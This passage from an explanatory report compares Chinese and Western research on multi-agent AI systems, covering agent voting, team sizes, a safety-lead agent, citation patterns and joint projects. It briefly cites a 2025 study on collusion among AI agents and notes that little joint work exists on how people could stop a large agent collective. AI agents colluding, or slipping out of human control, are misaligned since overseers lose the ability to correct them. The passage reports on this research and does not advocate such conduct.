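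Research on crowds could also improve voting among agents. The methods that Li and colleagues reviewed can estimate who copied whom and give less weight to repeated answers. Agents built on the same model can make the same errors without copying each other, so the voting software would have to account for that too.

Chinese projects are also larger. In the Western experiments, the sepsis team had nine agents and the biggest clinic team had 52, while Tsinghua's AgentSociety has more than 10,000. Nobody knows whether one safety lead would still help at that size. Neither Western experiment included human participants, whereas Wang Zhen and colleagues tested people with language-model partners. A safety lead may work differently when some members are people, because people can resent it.

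### Do the two sides cite each other and work together?

Chinese researchers have cited Western work from the start, as the references in Li and colleagues' survey show. Western researchers also cite Chinese work, but mostly for tools and experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues cite ChatDev, a system from Tsinghua University in which agents write software together, and MetaGPT, whose lead developers work at the Chinese company DeepWisdom. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on collusion by Ren and colleagues, which is probably one of the two Shanghai studies. Paliskara and colleagues include Alibaba's Qwen among the models they test.

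This literature barely mentions the crowd intelligence program. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues cite any of the main papers by Li Wei, Wu Wenjun or Pan Yunhe. None of the 30 institutions behind Hammond and colleagues' report is in China.

The most likely reason is that the two sides publish in different fields. Wu and colleagues wrote their 2024 study in Chinese for an engineering academy, and a safety researcher who searches for "multi-agent risk" is unlikely to find it. Engineers who study collective intelligence itself are better connected across the two sides. Casadei, for example, names two main general surveys of the subject, one by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

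Chinese and Western institutions have also done some joint work. Casadei also cites a 2018 paper by Zheng and colleagues on "artificial collective intelligence", which presents MAgent, a platform for training very large numbers of agents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London built it. The study of fair and selfish agents by Wang Zhen and colleagues has a co-author at New York University Abu Dhabi. Both projects are about how agents learn or cooperate, and joint experiments on how people could stop a large collective are much harder to find.
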